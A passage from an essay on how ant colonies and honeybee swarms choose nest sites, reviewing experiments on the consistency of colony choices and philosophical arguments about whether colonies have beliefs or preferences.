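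A colony could do this without weighing the value of its time. In the race example, a decision between one good and one poor nest takes 82.5 minutes on average. Replacing the poor nest with a second good one reduces the average to 75 minutes, because the good nest now has a faster rival. Decisions between similar nests would therefore be quick as long as both were fairly good. This would help the colony, but it would not mean that the colony or any ant had worked out how much was at stake.

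The effect of similarity on speed was less clear when nests differed in several ways. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* describes tests on ten colonies of *T. curvispinosus*, each with 14 to 35 workers. Every colony faced six pairs of nests that differed in one, two or all three of brightness, height and width of entrance. Colonies chose the expected nest significantly more often when the nests differed in all three ways than when they differed in one.

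Brightness alone, rather than the number of differences, could explain most of the improvement. Colonies almost always chose the dark nest when one nest was dark and the other bright. Brightness differed in neither of the pairs with one difference, in one of the two pairs with two differences, and in both pairs with three.

The experimenters did not detect an effect on how long colonies took to begin carrying nestmates, but the result was borderline (p = 0.054), and ten colonies are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Colonies became faster as they went through more tests, which suggests they were learning something about moving.

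When the nests differed only in height, colonies tended to choose the low one, although the experimenters expected the opposite because earlier work had found that these ants like high ceilings. In another test, both nests were bright, but one was high with a wide entrance and the other was low with a narrow entrance. Only half of the colonies moved, and all of those chose the low nest.

These choices do not show that the colonies were inconsistent. The low nests had twice the floor area of the high ones, to keep the volumes equal. Their entrances were also half as high, so an entrance of the same width had half the area. The ants may have been responding to these differences. In this kind of experiment, "accuracy" means agreement with the experimenters' ranking, so an unexpected choice may mean that the ranking is wrong.

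### Preferences that change with experience

A colony's experience can change its preferences, as Sasaki and Pratt showed in *Ants learn to rely on more informative attributes during decision-making* (2013). According to Lab Online's *Ants can change their priorities while househunting*, they first gave colonies of *T. rugatulus* a choice between a bright nest with a small entrance and a dark nest with a larger one. They then made each colony move several times, each time with two nests available. One nest was worse than the other only in entrance size for some colonies, and only in light for the rest. Finally, they gave the colonies the original choice again.

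Of the 26 colonies trained on entrances, 10 chose the nest with the small entrance before training and 17 chose it afterwards, according to Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds*. Of the 28 trained on light, 16 chose the dark nest before training and 19 afterwards. The second change is small, but the two groups' choices clearly diverged. Before training, 38% of the entrance group and 43% of the light group chose the small entrance. After training, 65% and 32% did.

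This change of preference is not obviously irrational. A person who has been choosing between houses that differ only in damp may reasonably pay more attention to damp in the next house she sees. The colony's ranking is still a disposition that lasts from one move to the next, though it can change. The experiment does not show whether the change was in the memories of individual ants. Sasaki told Live Science that testing ants outside their colonies would be a logical next step.

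In other experiments, colonies chose between two nests that were identical at the time of the move but had different histories. Tyler, Vassie and Sasaki (2024), in *Does the history of option quality affect nest site choice*, let colonies of *T. curvispinosus* explore two nests for five days, then destroyed the colonies' homes. In the control condition, one nest stayed darker than the other until the fifth day, when the experimenters made them equally bright. Of the 24 colonies that settled on one nest, 18 chose the one that had been darker.

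In the main condition, the better, darker nest grew brighter each day and the worse one grew darker, until they were equally bright on the fifth day. Fewer than half of the colonies chose the nest that had been getting worse, even though it had been the darker one until then. This result differed significantly from the control condition. The changes might just have confused the colonies, so Tyler and colleagues ran another experiment in which the two nests were equally good on average but the improving one was better on days three and four. This time, 18 of the 25 colonies that settled on one nest chose the improving one.

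The colonies seem to have considered the trend in each nest's quality as well as how good the nest had been. But Tyler and colleagues point out that the colonies could have relied on the fourth day alone. On that day the nests differed a lot in the control and the last experiment, where colonies had clear preferences, and only a little in the main condition, where they did not. Neither explanation makes the colonies irrational, because a deteriorating nest may keep deteriorating, and a recent inspection is usually a better guide than an old one.

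### Preferences that change with the options

Positive feedback, in which support for an option attracts more support, is a more serious challenge to colony consistency. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011), Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues used a general mathematical model to examine how this feedback affects groups choosing between two or more options.

A colony's choice depends largely on whether recruitment to a nest grows in proportion to its existing support or faster. Suppose nest A has 60 supporters and nest B has 40, and ignore any difference in quality. If recruitment is proportional to support, new recruits split 60 to 40 and A's share stays the same. If it is proportional to the square of support, they split 3,600 to 1,600, or about 69 to 31, and A's share grows. When recruitment grows this fast, a worse nest that gets ahead by chance can lock the colony into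 choosing it.

In the model, decisions are best when feedback is just strong enough to make this kind of lock-in possible. With weaker feedback, the best option leads, but perhaps only slightly. In one case with three options, it has 36% of the support and each of the others has 32%. With much stronger feedback, most members agree, but often on the wrong option.

The ideal strength of feedback rises with the number of options. A group whose feedback suits a choice between two nests will therefore perform differently with three, and a nest it does not choose can change its relative preference for the best option. A group tuned for four options can do worse with only two. Nicolis and colleagues argue that we should expect some apparent irrationality from any group that relies on strong positive feedback.

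Slime moulds are single-celled organisms that explore by growing tubes between food sources, and tubes with more flow grow thicker. Their preference between two foods can change when experimenters add a third, even though they have no brain to compare the options. Lacking a central decision-maker is therefore not enough to stop irrelevant options from affecting a choice.

Nicolis and colleagues suggest that *Temnothorax* colonies are more consistent because tandem running provides only weak feedback, roughly in proportion to the number of recruiters. In their model, this kind of feedback always leaves the best option with the most support. This may not be the whole explanation, because scouts switch to carrying, which is faster, once a nest has enough ants in it, and that gives a nest with an early lead an extra advantage. So the colonies might be less consistent in some conditions, for example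 when damage to the old nest leads scouts to use a low quorum.

The model of honeybee stop signals by Pais and colleagues also implies that adding a second mediocre site can keep a swarm from accepting the first. The decoy experiments used ants, so we can't infer from them whether real swarms behave this way.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Circular preferences can arise from a simple rule for weighing two attributes. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* illustrates this with ice cream, where William Sulis chooses the tastier kind unless it is much more likely to cause heartburn. We can construct the same kind of rule for nests. Suppose a colony chooses the darker of two nests unless its entrance is more than 2 mm wider:

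- Nest A is very dark, with a 5 mm entrance.
- Nest B is fairly dark, with a 3.5 mm entrance.
- Nest C is bright, with a 2 mm entrance.

The colony prefers A to B and B to C because the preferred nest is darker and its entrance is only 1.5 mm wider. But it prefers C to A because A's entrance is 3 mm wider. If experimenters kept offering the colony the nest it preferred to its present one, it would move from C to B to A and back to C, and could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

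Sulis and Khan found circular choices when they simulated colonies of *T. albipennis* choosing nests. This shows that rules like the ants' can produce circles, but not that real colonies follow them closely enough to do so. Live colonies' preferences among Pratt's three nest designs were not circular. But this test was not very demanding, because none of the less preferred nests had a smaller entrance or a larger cavity than the nests ranked above it, so the ants never had to trade one attribute for the other. A harder test would use nests like those in the example, each better than the next in one respect and worse in another.

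It would also have to follow each colony separately. If one colony ranks the nests A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, each has consistent preferences. But two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the totals are circular. Totals can also hide a few colonies with circular preferences among many without them. A colony that followed the majority of its ants could likewise have circular preferences if the ants ranked nests differently, even if each ant's preferences were consistent.

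### The lone ant as a comparison

These experiments compare colonies with isolated ants, but as Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge, workers rarely make decisions away from their colony and did not evolve to live alone. A lone ant has to find nests, assess them, choose one and carry the brood without help. In a colony, a scout might do only some of this, and usually for just one nest.

There is fairly good evidence that a colony choosing a nest is more consistent than one of its ants doing the whole job alone. The evidence is much weaker that ants are inconsistent in their normal role and that the colony corrects them. The decoy and overload experiments suggest that an ant becomes inconsistent when she has to deal with several nests at once, which scouts in a colony seldom do.

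Individual ants can be quite consistent when they have only one thing to judge. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, tested 336 workers of another ant species, *Myrmica kotokui*, one at a time. They tested each worker three times with a 3.5% sugar solution and a 4% one. All but 29 responded the same way every time. Of the consistent workers, 104 drank both solutions, 84 drank neither, and 119 drank only the stronger one.

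Yamamoto and Hasegawa then gave all six colonies a choice between the two solutions, and in every colony more workers drank the stronger one. Similar numbers of ants arrived at each dish, and the difference came almost entirely from workers that had accepted only the stronger solution when tested alone. The colonies' preferences were consistent here because their members' preferences were consistent. The experiment tested food, and each ant accepted or refused what was in front of her, so it doesn't show what the ants would do if they had to compare several nests.

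Isolated ants may be a better guide to cases where a few ants decide for the rest, as when a split colony reunites. If the ants that carry the others compare nests as isolated ants seem to, a decoy might affect a reunion more than an ordinary move. Very small colonies could also be vulnerable, because a colony with one scout has little protection against her biases. Some of the ten colonies of *T. curvispinosus* sent out only one or two scouts. If colonies are consistent because they have many scouts that each know little, they should become less consistent as the number of scouts falls.

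## What a colony's belief or preference would consist in

A colony could choose consistently, whatever decoys it met, and still have no preferences. A kitchen scale ranks the same two bags of flour the same way every time, but nobody thinks it prefers the heavier one. Philosophers disagree about what else a preference requires, and their standards give different results for a honeybee swarm whose scouts have found several cavities and still disagree.

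### Prediction, agency and representation

The most permissive standard comes from the philosopher Dennett (1981), who argues in *True Believers* that anything counts as a believer if the intentional stance reliably and extensively predicts its behaviour. Taking this stance means working out what a rational agent in its position ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. We usually predict people's behaviour this way. Dennett distinguishes this from predictions based on physics or design. A cook relies on physics to predict what will happen to a pot on a hot burner, while someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven relies on its design, without needing to know what is inside.

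Sometimes the stance adds nothing to what we already know. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would correctly predict that it will stay put, but we already knew that and made up the belief and desire to fit. With people and animals, the stance lets us make predictions that we could not make in any other practical way.

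Dennett argues that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether its predictions come true is an objective fact, so belief does not depend only on the observer. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they did not see that the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements.

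According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), Philip Pettit and Christian List, who worked with Seeley on the model of scouts' independence, hold that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) adds that an agent must pursue its goals flexibly. A simple robot that finds bottles lying on a table and stands them up counts as an agent because it adjusts to each bottle's size, shape and position. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but it copes with too little variation to count. The robot can still fail, either because bad lighting misleads it about where a bottle is or because it knocks the bottle to the floor.

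Other philosophers want to know more about what happens inside a group. In *Distributing cognition*, Huebner (2008) defends collective minds but argues that successful prediction can never show that a group literally has beliefs. We can also predict how grass seed will behave by saying that a night in the freezer makes it think winter is over. People readily talk this way. In an experiment Huebner describes, almost everyone who watched groups of shapes moving together on a screen explained what the groups were trying to do.

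On a representational standard, a believer must have an inner state that represents things as being a certain way. It must be possible for the state to be false, and other processes must use it. A car's fuel gauge illustrates these requirements. A float in the tank moves the needle, and the driver uses the needle to decide when to fill up. If the float sticks, the needle is wrong. If nobody used the needle, its position would still be an effect of the fuel level, but it wouldn't represent that level.

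### A swarm midway through its choice

Suppose 60 scouts support cavity A, 30 support B and 10 support C. This distribution is the best candidate for a belief-like state of the swarm. The individual bees are unlikely to hold the same belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes "summative" accounts, on which saying that a group believes something is shorthand for saying that most of its members believe it. On such an account, this swarm does not believe that A is the best site, because most of its bees have seen no site.

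The distribution of bees among the sites tracks how good the sites are. When Seeley and Buhrman (2001) alternately improved and worsened one of the Appledore nest boxes, the number of bees there rose and fell with its condition three times, though they tested only one swarm this way.

The distribution affects both recruitment and the quorum. Recruitment depends on each site's share of the dancing, and the quorum depends on the number of bees at one cavity. When scouts respond to a quorum by piping, the rest of the cluster gets ready to fly, although most of those bees know nothing about the sites.

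The distribution also preserves information, because as long as a few scouts keep visiting B, the swarm can fall back on it if something happens to A. When Seeley and Buhrman spoiled the better of two boxes by enlarging its entrance, all three swarms they tested adopted the other one. *Swarm cognition in honey bees* (Passino, Seeley and Visscher, 2008) lists a spatially distributed memory among the features that swarms share with vertebrate brains.

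Someone taking the intentional stance would have predicted this. If a swarm wants a roomy, well-protected home and has noticed what its scouts have noticed, it should choose A, and B if A gets worse. Such predictions can fail. Dennett's basic rule is to credit a system with every relevant truth that its experience has made available, but one Appledore swarm chose a mediocre box after its scouts had found a better one. The rule also fails for people, who forget things. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what people believe when they deceive themselves or seem to contradict themselves, and the same could be true of a swarm that takes off divided. A more serious problem is that there is little to predict about a swarm, because it spends its few days on a single task.

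Pettit is more confident, writing that ant colonies and beehives act for recognisable goals much as a single animal does, even though their members are agents too. By contrast, strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child do not become a group agent, because nothing about the chain determines what they would have done if the child had been in danger on a crumbling cliff. But the way a swarm works does determine what it would do if A got worse or if some of A's supporters gave up. Supporters give up all the time, and others replace them.

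### Wrong, ignorant or unlucky

To meet a representational standard, the swarm must also be capable of error. A bad outcome does not show that it made one:

- Lightning destroys the tree a month after the swarm moves in. The swarm was unlucky.
- A much better cavity stood just beyond the area that scouts searched. The swarm was ignorant of it, but it could still have been right about the sites it knew.
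- The swarm chooses a good cavity and loses its queen on the way. Like the robot that knocks a bottle to the floor, it failed in action and may have got nothing wrong about the world.
- Someone enlarges the entrance of the favoured cavity while most of its supporters are at the cluster. Until scouts go back and lose interest, the swarm is wrong about the cavity.
- Scouts build up a quorum at a 15-litre box although others have inspected a 40-litre one. The swarm is wrong if its state means "this is the best site we have found", but not if it means "this site is good enough".

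Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a way to choose between two such readings. Suppose we want to know whether a monkey's alarm call is meant to make its companions believe a leopard is nearby, or just to make them climb a tree. We would look for a range of situations in which the call tends to produce the belief but not always the climbing.

We can similarly look for cases where "best" and "good enough" predict different behaviour. If strong support meant only that a site was good enough, we would not expect a swarm to abandon an acceptable box that already had strong support. But in one of the Appledore trials, many bees were already visiting a mediocre box when scouts found the good one, and the swarm still chose the good box. This result favours the "best" reading, on which the swarm that settled for a mediocre box made a mistake.

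The quorum supports reading the colony's state as "this cavity is good enough" rather than "this cavity is the best". Take-off depends on how many bees are at one cavity, regardless of support for the others. *Quorum sensing during nest-site selection by honeybee swarms* (Seeley and Visscher, 2004) reported an experiment in which five neighbouring boxes spread the scouts out and delayed take-off. If a state's content depends on what must be true for its use to succeed, the content of the quorum state is only that the colony can survive in the cavity. Recruitment is more comparative, because dances for different cavities compete for the same followers.

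There may be no single right answer to whether a swarm believes that a cavity is the best site or only that it is good enough. Bennett and Dennett agree that if no evidence could settle which of two things an animal believes, there is no fact about which one it believes. The swarm can still be wrong. If someone spoils its favourite cavity, the swarm at first continues to favour it, although the cavity is now neither the best site nor good enough.

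### Belief, preference or intention

The distribution of scouts looks like a belief about the sites, but it could also be a preference for site A, since it largely determines which site the swarm will choose. It could even be an intention to go to A, since the swarm starts preparing to fly once enough bees are there.

A swarm can agree on a site without intending to leave for it right away. When storm clouds stopped the piping for the second time in one of Seeley and Visscher's swarms, scouts were still dancing strongly for the favoured box and no other.

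Just before take-off, the number of bees at the chosen site usually drops sharply, yet the swarm keeps preparing to leave. Similarly, a person who has decided to go out stops weighing the options and looks for her keys. If a swarm has an intention, it is more likely to consist in the piping and the warm flight muscles than in the distribution of scouts.

Belief and preference are harder to separate. A belief is supposed to fit the world, and a desire leads us to change it, but in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) proposes that some representations both describe the world and direct action. Millikan names them after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

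The distribution of scouts among cavities seems both to describe the cavities and to direct where the swarm will live. If a cavity gets worse, scouts withdraw their support rather than repair it, until the distribution matches the cavity again, as a belief should. But if most scouts favour a cavity and the swarm is still hanging from its branch, the swarm moves there, as it would to satisfy a desire.

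This does not fit the usual pattern of belief and desire, in which neither leads to action without the other. Two neighbours may both believe that the top-floor flat is the best in the building, and so both would recommend it, but only the one who wants to move rings the landlord. If one state plays both roles in a swarm, we cannot change the belief while keeping the desire fixed, or the other way round. Calling that state both a belief and a desire may then just be describing the same thing twice.

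One reply is that simple minds need not have separate beliefs and preferences. A state that only describes the world is useless to an animal that cannot combine it with a separate state about what it wants, which takes some ability to reason. An animal without that ability could still get by with single states that serve as both belief and preference, and perhaps a swarm does the same.

Artiga raises a problem for this reply in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. Teleosemantics explains the content of a state by the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use it. Artiga argues that, on this approach, if simple representations are both descriptive and directive, then all representations must be, including ours. Being both would then not be special to simple minds, and it would hardly count against the swarm having beliefs, since our own beliefs would be both too.

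The swarm's taste in cavities may also be a better candidate for its preference than the distribution of scouts. A preference-like state is a stable disposition, and the taste is much more stable than the distribution, which can change completely within an hour. Seeley found that swarms, whatever their size, prefer cavities of 40 litres to those of 10 or 100. This taste consists in how scouts respond to the cavities they inspect and to one another, so the swarm has it before any scout has found a site. We could then say that the swarm has a standing preference for certain kinds of cavity, and that the distribution of scouts is its belief about which available site suits it best.

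This separates belief from preference only in part, because the distribution of scouts' support already reflects the swarm's preferences. If bees came to prefer large entrances, support would shift even though the cavities had not changed. By contrast, someone who decides she wants a bigger kitchen does not change her belief about the size of the one she has. The number of scouts supporting A depends on its volume, entrance and dryness together, so it cannot be a belief about any one of them.

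### How many uses the state has

We can usually use a belief in many ways. Someone who believes there is a café on the corner can go there for coffee, direct a tourist to it, or avoid it because a former boss eats there. Pettit thinks the attitudes of a group agent must likewise form a web, linked by habits of inference. If a state has only one effect, it is hard to say why we should call it a belief and not just a trigger.

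The distribution of scouts has several effects, but they all serve the same goal. It guides recruitment, sets off piping, and gives the swarm something to rely on after a failed flight. It also combines with information about the weather, but in a very simple way, since dark clouds stop the piping whichever site the scouts favour. It would look more like reasoning if the threat of rain made scouts favour a drier cavity.

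The preference for 40 litres does not seem to come from reasoning, either. The preferred volume does not depend on the size of the swarm, which suggests that the swarm does not work out how much space it needs from how many bees it has. The preference may still be sensible, since a small colony can grow into its home.

A swarm would also struggle to use what it knows about a site to avoid that site. A person who believes a flat is damp can remember this for years and stay away. But if all the scouts reject a cavity, they stop visiting and advertising it, and the distribution of scouts is then the same as if nobody had found it, even though individual scouts may remember rejecting it.

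*Temnothorax* colonies are more flexible in some ways. They lower their quorum in harsh conditions, so the same number of ants at a site can make scouts start carrying nestmates in an emergency but not in calm weather. This resembles two people who share a belief but want different things. Colonies can also gather information before they need it, as they did in Stroeymeyt and colleagues' experiment. But those ants relied on individual memories, so the experiment is at least as good evidence for belief-like states in individual ants as in colonies.

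If a belief must be usable for new goals, the distribution of scouts probably isn't a belief. It can still be a belief-like state, which only has to track how things are, be capable of error and guide action. This standard may be too generous, depending on what else meets it.

### The thermostat

A thermostat seems to qualify as having a belief. Its reading tracks the temperature of a room, can be wrong if someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, and turns the boiler on and off. Many people conclude that any standard for belief that a swarm could meet is too low.

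Dennett accepts that a thermostat has beliefs, perhaps half a dozen, but treats it as an extreme case. Nothing in the device is specifically about heat, since with a different sensor and switch it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. We could give it an eye to notice people shivering, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition would make the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, and so give us more reason to say that its states are about temperature.

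Bennett would rather exclude thermostats. He thinks we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unites actions that otherwise have nothing in common, a requirement he calls the unity condition. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we do not need to mention what the creature wants. But another animal might pursue food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The only thing these episodes have in common may be that the animal does something likely to get it food. Bennett regards meeting the unity condition as a matter of degree.

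The table compares a thermostat with the swarms that Seeley and Buhrman and Seeley and Visscher studied.

| | Thermostat | Honeybee swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Information it uses | One temperature | At least six properties of each site, often for a dozen or more sites |
| Response to the same input | The same unless someone turns the dial | Varies: a 15-litre box drew one or two bees until the better box got worse, and then the swarm chose it |
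| Possible actions | Turn the boiler on or off | Keep searching, prepare to leave, call off a flight, fly to any of the sites, regroup and try again |
| Correction of errors | None of its own | Scouts revisit a site and support shifts |
| Separation of goal and information | Complete: the dial and the sensor are independent | Partial: support for a site reflects both its condition and the bees' taste |

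The unity condition separates the two fairly well. Swarms choose cavities that lie in different directions and vary in their features, and the same box sometimes attracts a swarm and sometimes doesn't. The chosen sites have in common that each looks like the best home available. The quorum that precedes every move doesn't count as a single stimulus that always produces the same response, because it forms within the swarm and the unity condition concerns stimuli from the environment. Some pattern of brain activity presumably precedes every time an animal hunts for food, too, and we do not conclude from this that the animal has no desires.

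Pettit's demand for flexibility also separates a colony from a thermostat, which copes with little more variation than a sunflower does. But a thermostat meets the three conditions he set with List, at least if we read them loosely, because its sensor represents the temperature, its dial sets a goal, and its switch acts on both.

A thermostat separates its goal from its information more than a swarm does, since we can turn up the dial without changing what the sensor registers. But a thermostat has no beliefs, so this separation cannot be enough to make something a believer. That the swarm combines the two is therefore weaker evidence against its having beliefs than it first seemed.

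Still, the swarm owes most of its advantages to its scouts. The number of bees at a site is, by itself, no richer than a temperature reading. Seeley and Buhrman note that nectar foragers adjust their dances to the quality of flowers in much the same way, so even the way support builds up is not specific to choosing homes. The numbers are about a cavity because bees that can explore and assess cavities keep going back to it. Huebner considers a similar objection, that groups have no representations beyond those in their members' minds. He replies that a person's representations often depend on representations in simpler systems within her mind, and we do not conclude that she has none of her own.

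## Whether colony-level attitudes explain more than the rules each insect follows

Even if a swarm has a state that tracks which cavity is best, we may not need to mention it to explain what the swarm does. List and colleagues' simulated swarm could reliably find the best site, although its program contained only rules for individual scouts and nothing that represented the swarm's preferences. If you knew the rules and the position of every scout, learning that the swarm prefers the best site would not help you predict anything more.

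The reductive challenge is that if rules for individual insects reproduce everything a colony does, then talk of what the colony wants is shorthand. A commuter might say that the traffic wants to use the side streets today, meaning only that many drivers have each decided to use them. The commuter is right about where the cars are going, but the traffic has no desire beyond those of the drivers.

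The rules also explain failures that are puzzling if we think only about preferences. One Appledore swarm passed over the best box its scouts had found because neither of the scouts that had been inside danced for it.

### Whether the colony's states do any work

In *Against Group Cognitive States*, the philosopher Robert Rupert develops this challenge for human groups, building on a case he made in 2005. Suppose Microsoft hires Sally. Members of a committee voted to hire her, someone sent the letter, and someone else arranged her pay. Their thoughts and actions, along with the documents they passed around, seem to explain the whole event, so Microsoft's own intention to develop a new operating system would have nothing left to explain. Rupert argues that if group cognitive states explain nothing further, and we have no independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude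 that they don't exist. He accepts that new evidence could change this.

Some defenders of group minds accept the same test. According to a review of his book *Macrocognition*, Huebner thinks we should posit representational states only when they add something to our explanations. He finds no collective intentionality in the Manhattan Project, because its organisation served the goals of its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. An insect colony has no such director, so we cannot dismiss colony-level states for that reason.

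Huebner and others object that Rupert's argument would also show that people have no beliefs, since neurons presumably explain everything a person does. Rupert replies that we each have first-person evidence of our own mental states. He also argues that if we drop Microsoft's intention because its employees' intentions are enough, we still have a psychological explanation, just a simpler one. But if we dropped people's beliefs in favour of neurons, we would lose psychological explanation altogether, along with patterns in behaviour that we cannot state neatly in terms of neurons.

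We have no first-person evidence for bees or swarms, so that part of Rupert's reply doesn't apply to them. Whether the rest applies depends on what a bee is like. If each scout has a belief-like state about her cavity, the swarm resembles Microsoft, and attributing a separate belief to the swarm may be unnecessary. But if each scout is only a bundle of reflexes, the relation between scouts and swarm is more like that between neurons and a person, which Rupert's argument doesn't cover. The simpler the insects are, the less his argument counts against colony beliefs. Anyone who thinks that neither bees nor swarms have beliefs needs a different argument for the claim about swarms.

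Another of Rupert's arguments has the same limit. A person can warn the police by flipping a light switch, and flip the switch by reaching for it, but she does not reach by intentionally doing something else, so reaching is a basic action. Rupert suggests that groups may have no basic actions, because they act only through the intentional actions of their members, and that they may therefore never act intentionally. A swarm flies only because its bees fly, but if the bees do not fly intentionally, the swarm's flight could still be a basic action.

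Rupert discusses one animal case. If one feeding site has 80% of the food and another has 20%, the animals nearby often divide between the sites in about the same proportions. A single great tit also divides its visits in proportion to the food it has found at each site. If we released a hundred great tits, adding up their individual visits would explain how the flock spread out, even though the group would seem to have solved how to use its food efficiently.

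A swarm's choice of home is not simply the sum of its scouts' choices. Most scouts visit only one site, so they don't choose between sites as the swarm does. Scouts also don't distribute themselves in proportion to the quality of the sites. Most end up at one site because of how they recruit and stop one another. Rupert could reply that rules for individuals still explain the result, since those rules include responses to other individuals. That may be true, but the evidence from great tits doesn't show it.

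A group could also have a state that adds nothing to the explanation of its behavior. A swarm's mass is just the sum of its bees' masses, but the swarm still has mass. Rupert considers whether groups might have cognitive states in the same way, if our best theory of individual minds implied that anything with a certain structure has them. He thinks ordinary groups lack the right structure. They have nothing much like a person's short-term memory, for example.

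For swarms, the answer depends on how much structure we require a belief to have. The distribution of scouts can count as a belief-like state even if we don't need it to explain anything, so the remaining question is whether mentioning it is useful. Beliefs in a fuller sense require more structure, and Rupert's reply is much stronger when applied to them.

### Lifting a piano and solving a problem

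In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) argue that groups have some of the cognitive capacities we usually ascribe to individuals, such as memory and problem solving. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015), Kirk Ludwig replies that this kind of argument is often invalid. If four people lift a piano together, it doesn't follow that the group is a fifth agent, even though one person who lifted it alone would be the agent who did so.

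Ludwig explains this through the two meanings of "we lifted a piano". It can mean that each of us lifted a piano alone, or that there was a single lifting to which each of us contributed. Neither meaning implies an agent besides the people. "We solved the crossword" works the same way.

Likewise, "The swarm chose the cavity" can mean that many scouts contributed to a single outcome, so the sentence can be true even if the swarm has no preference. But Ludwig's account of how people solve problems together does not fit scouts. He thinks each person must intentionally contribute to a shared goal, and we have no reason to think that scouts have a shared plan.

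Ludwig thinks that in some cases of this kind, nobody has solved a problem. One of his examples is the paths that people wear across a lawn between university buildings. Each walker wants a short route but finds it easier to follow a path that others have made. Under the right conditions, the paths come close to the shortest network that connects all the buildings, and finding that network is a hard mathematical problem. Theiner and colleagues treat this as problem solving by the group. Ludwig disagrees because none of the walkers was trying to minimise the total length. Similarly, someone who stumbles on treasure while out for exercise has not solved the problem of paying off her mortgage.

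He extends this to ants and termites that coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings. Evolution may have given them their responses because the results are useful. But he thinks this explains how behaviour can look intelligent when no animal represents the goal.

The walkers care about their own convenience, which has nothing to do with the total length of the paths. But a scout inspects a cavity for the features that make it a good home, and her inspection affects the swarm's choice. When simulated scouts copied dances without judging the sites, the swarm could agree on a poor one. So a good choice is not a by-product of scouts pursuing something else.

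Still, Ludwig requires something in the swarm to represent finding the best cavity as a problem to be solved, and nothing seems to. But his standard is very demanding. A hen that walks round a fence to reach some grain may not represent the fence as a problem, yet we would say that she wants the grain. So failing Ludwig's test does not rule out the swarm having a preference-like state.

Ludwig also criticises the principle that if a process would count as cognitive in someone's head, it counts as cognitive in a group. If only the inputs and outputs have to match, he thinks the principle is false, because it matters how a system gets from one to the other. If the process has to match too, we need to know already that it is cognitive, and imagining it inside a head doesn't help. The comparison between swarms and accumulator models of the brain is better than the examples he discusses, because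 the steps of the process match as well as the result, but it leaves open whether those steps amount to thinking. Ludwig accepts that a group could in principle have a mind, and denies only that these examples show that any group does.

### Traits that only the group has

The social manifestation thesis, on which individuals show some psychological properties only in groups, also treats those properties as belonging to individuals. Wilson thinks that what happens around a person can be part of her remembering or thinking, and not only a trigger for it. For example, a couple might prompt each other to recall a holiday that neither could have recalled alone, but each of them would still be the one who remembers it.

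The group mind hypothesis, by contrast, says that the group itself has the mental states. Wilson thinks defenders of group minds have to find something that the social manifestation thesis cannot explain. This is difficult with people because remembering and deciding are what he calls multi-level traits, which either a group or an individual could have. Similarly, a dog's mock bite counts as play only if the other dog treats it as play, but to explain it we may need to mention only what each dog has in mind.

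Wilson thinks insects are different because their most impressive abilities are group-only traits. A honeybee colony adjusts its number of foragers to the richness of a nectar source, and it is implausible that any single bee does this. Deciding among nest sites looks like another example. If no bee decides among the sites, the group can't be bringing out an ability that individual bees have. He therefore suspects we need to posit states of the colony.

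We can set out the argument in steps:

1. A swarm decides among sites.
2. No bee decides among sites.
3. So deciding among sites is a trait of the swarm and not of its bees.
4. Deciding is mental.
5. So the swarm has a mental trait.

The first three steps concern who has the trait, not whether it is mental. Many traits that only groups have are clearly not mental. Ludwig gives the example of waves, which are a feature of water but not of its molecules. A swarm can split around a building and join up again, which no single bee can do, but this doesn't require a mind.

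The argument therefore depends on what "decides" means. If it means that which site the swarm ends up at depends on the quality of the sites, then swarms certainly decide, but step 4 is doubtful. If it means that the swarm acts on a preference, then deciding is mental, but step 1 assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

Longhorn crazy ants provide a good test, because teams of them carry food too large for one ant. When a team runs into an obstacle, it slides sideways until it reaches the edge and gets past. Most carriers pull in whatever direction the load is already moving, so once it can no longer move forward, they keep it sliding sideways. No ant has to notice the obstacle or change what she is doing. Getting round the obstacle is useful, looks clever and is something only the team does, but we can explain it by mechanics.

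The same ants also show how much a colony's behavior can depend on one member. Carriers often lose track of the nest. An ant that knows the way then grabs the load and pulls towards home, and the others follow. After about ten seconds she loses her bearings too and becomes an ordinary carrier, and the next informed ant to arrive takes over. An alarm is even simpler, since one ant detects danger and releases a scent, and her nestmates react.

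House-hunting falls between these cases. Scouts judge sites for themselves, but the colony's choice draws on more judgements than any one scout could make. House-hunting is also a better candidate for involving a belief-like state than the sideways slide, because it depends on what the insects have found out. So a colony's behaviour does not look more mind-like just because its members contribute less to it.

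The large contribution of single insects is not surprising. Their ancestors could learn and navigate long before they lived in colonies, so colonies could build on these abilities. Ants also move around constantly and mostly do not recognise one another, so they lack the fairly stable connections through which neurons can compute. A colony of much simpler members might therefore struggle to work as a brain does.

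*Temnothorax* ants may not even need a group to choose among nests. An isolated ant with brood to rescue can choose between two nests, and she seems to compare them more than a scout in a colony does. The social manifestation thesis still fits badly, but for the opposite reason, since ants seem to compare nests mainly when they are alone. The same test can't be done with honeybees, because a lone scout cannot set up home.

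The thesis applies better to smaller parts of the process. A *Temnothorax* scout's readiness to carry nestmates is her own disposition, but it is triggered mostly by the presence of other ants at the new site.

### What bees, ants and neurons have in common

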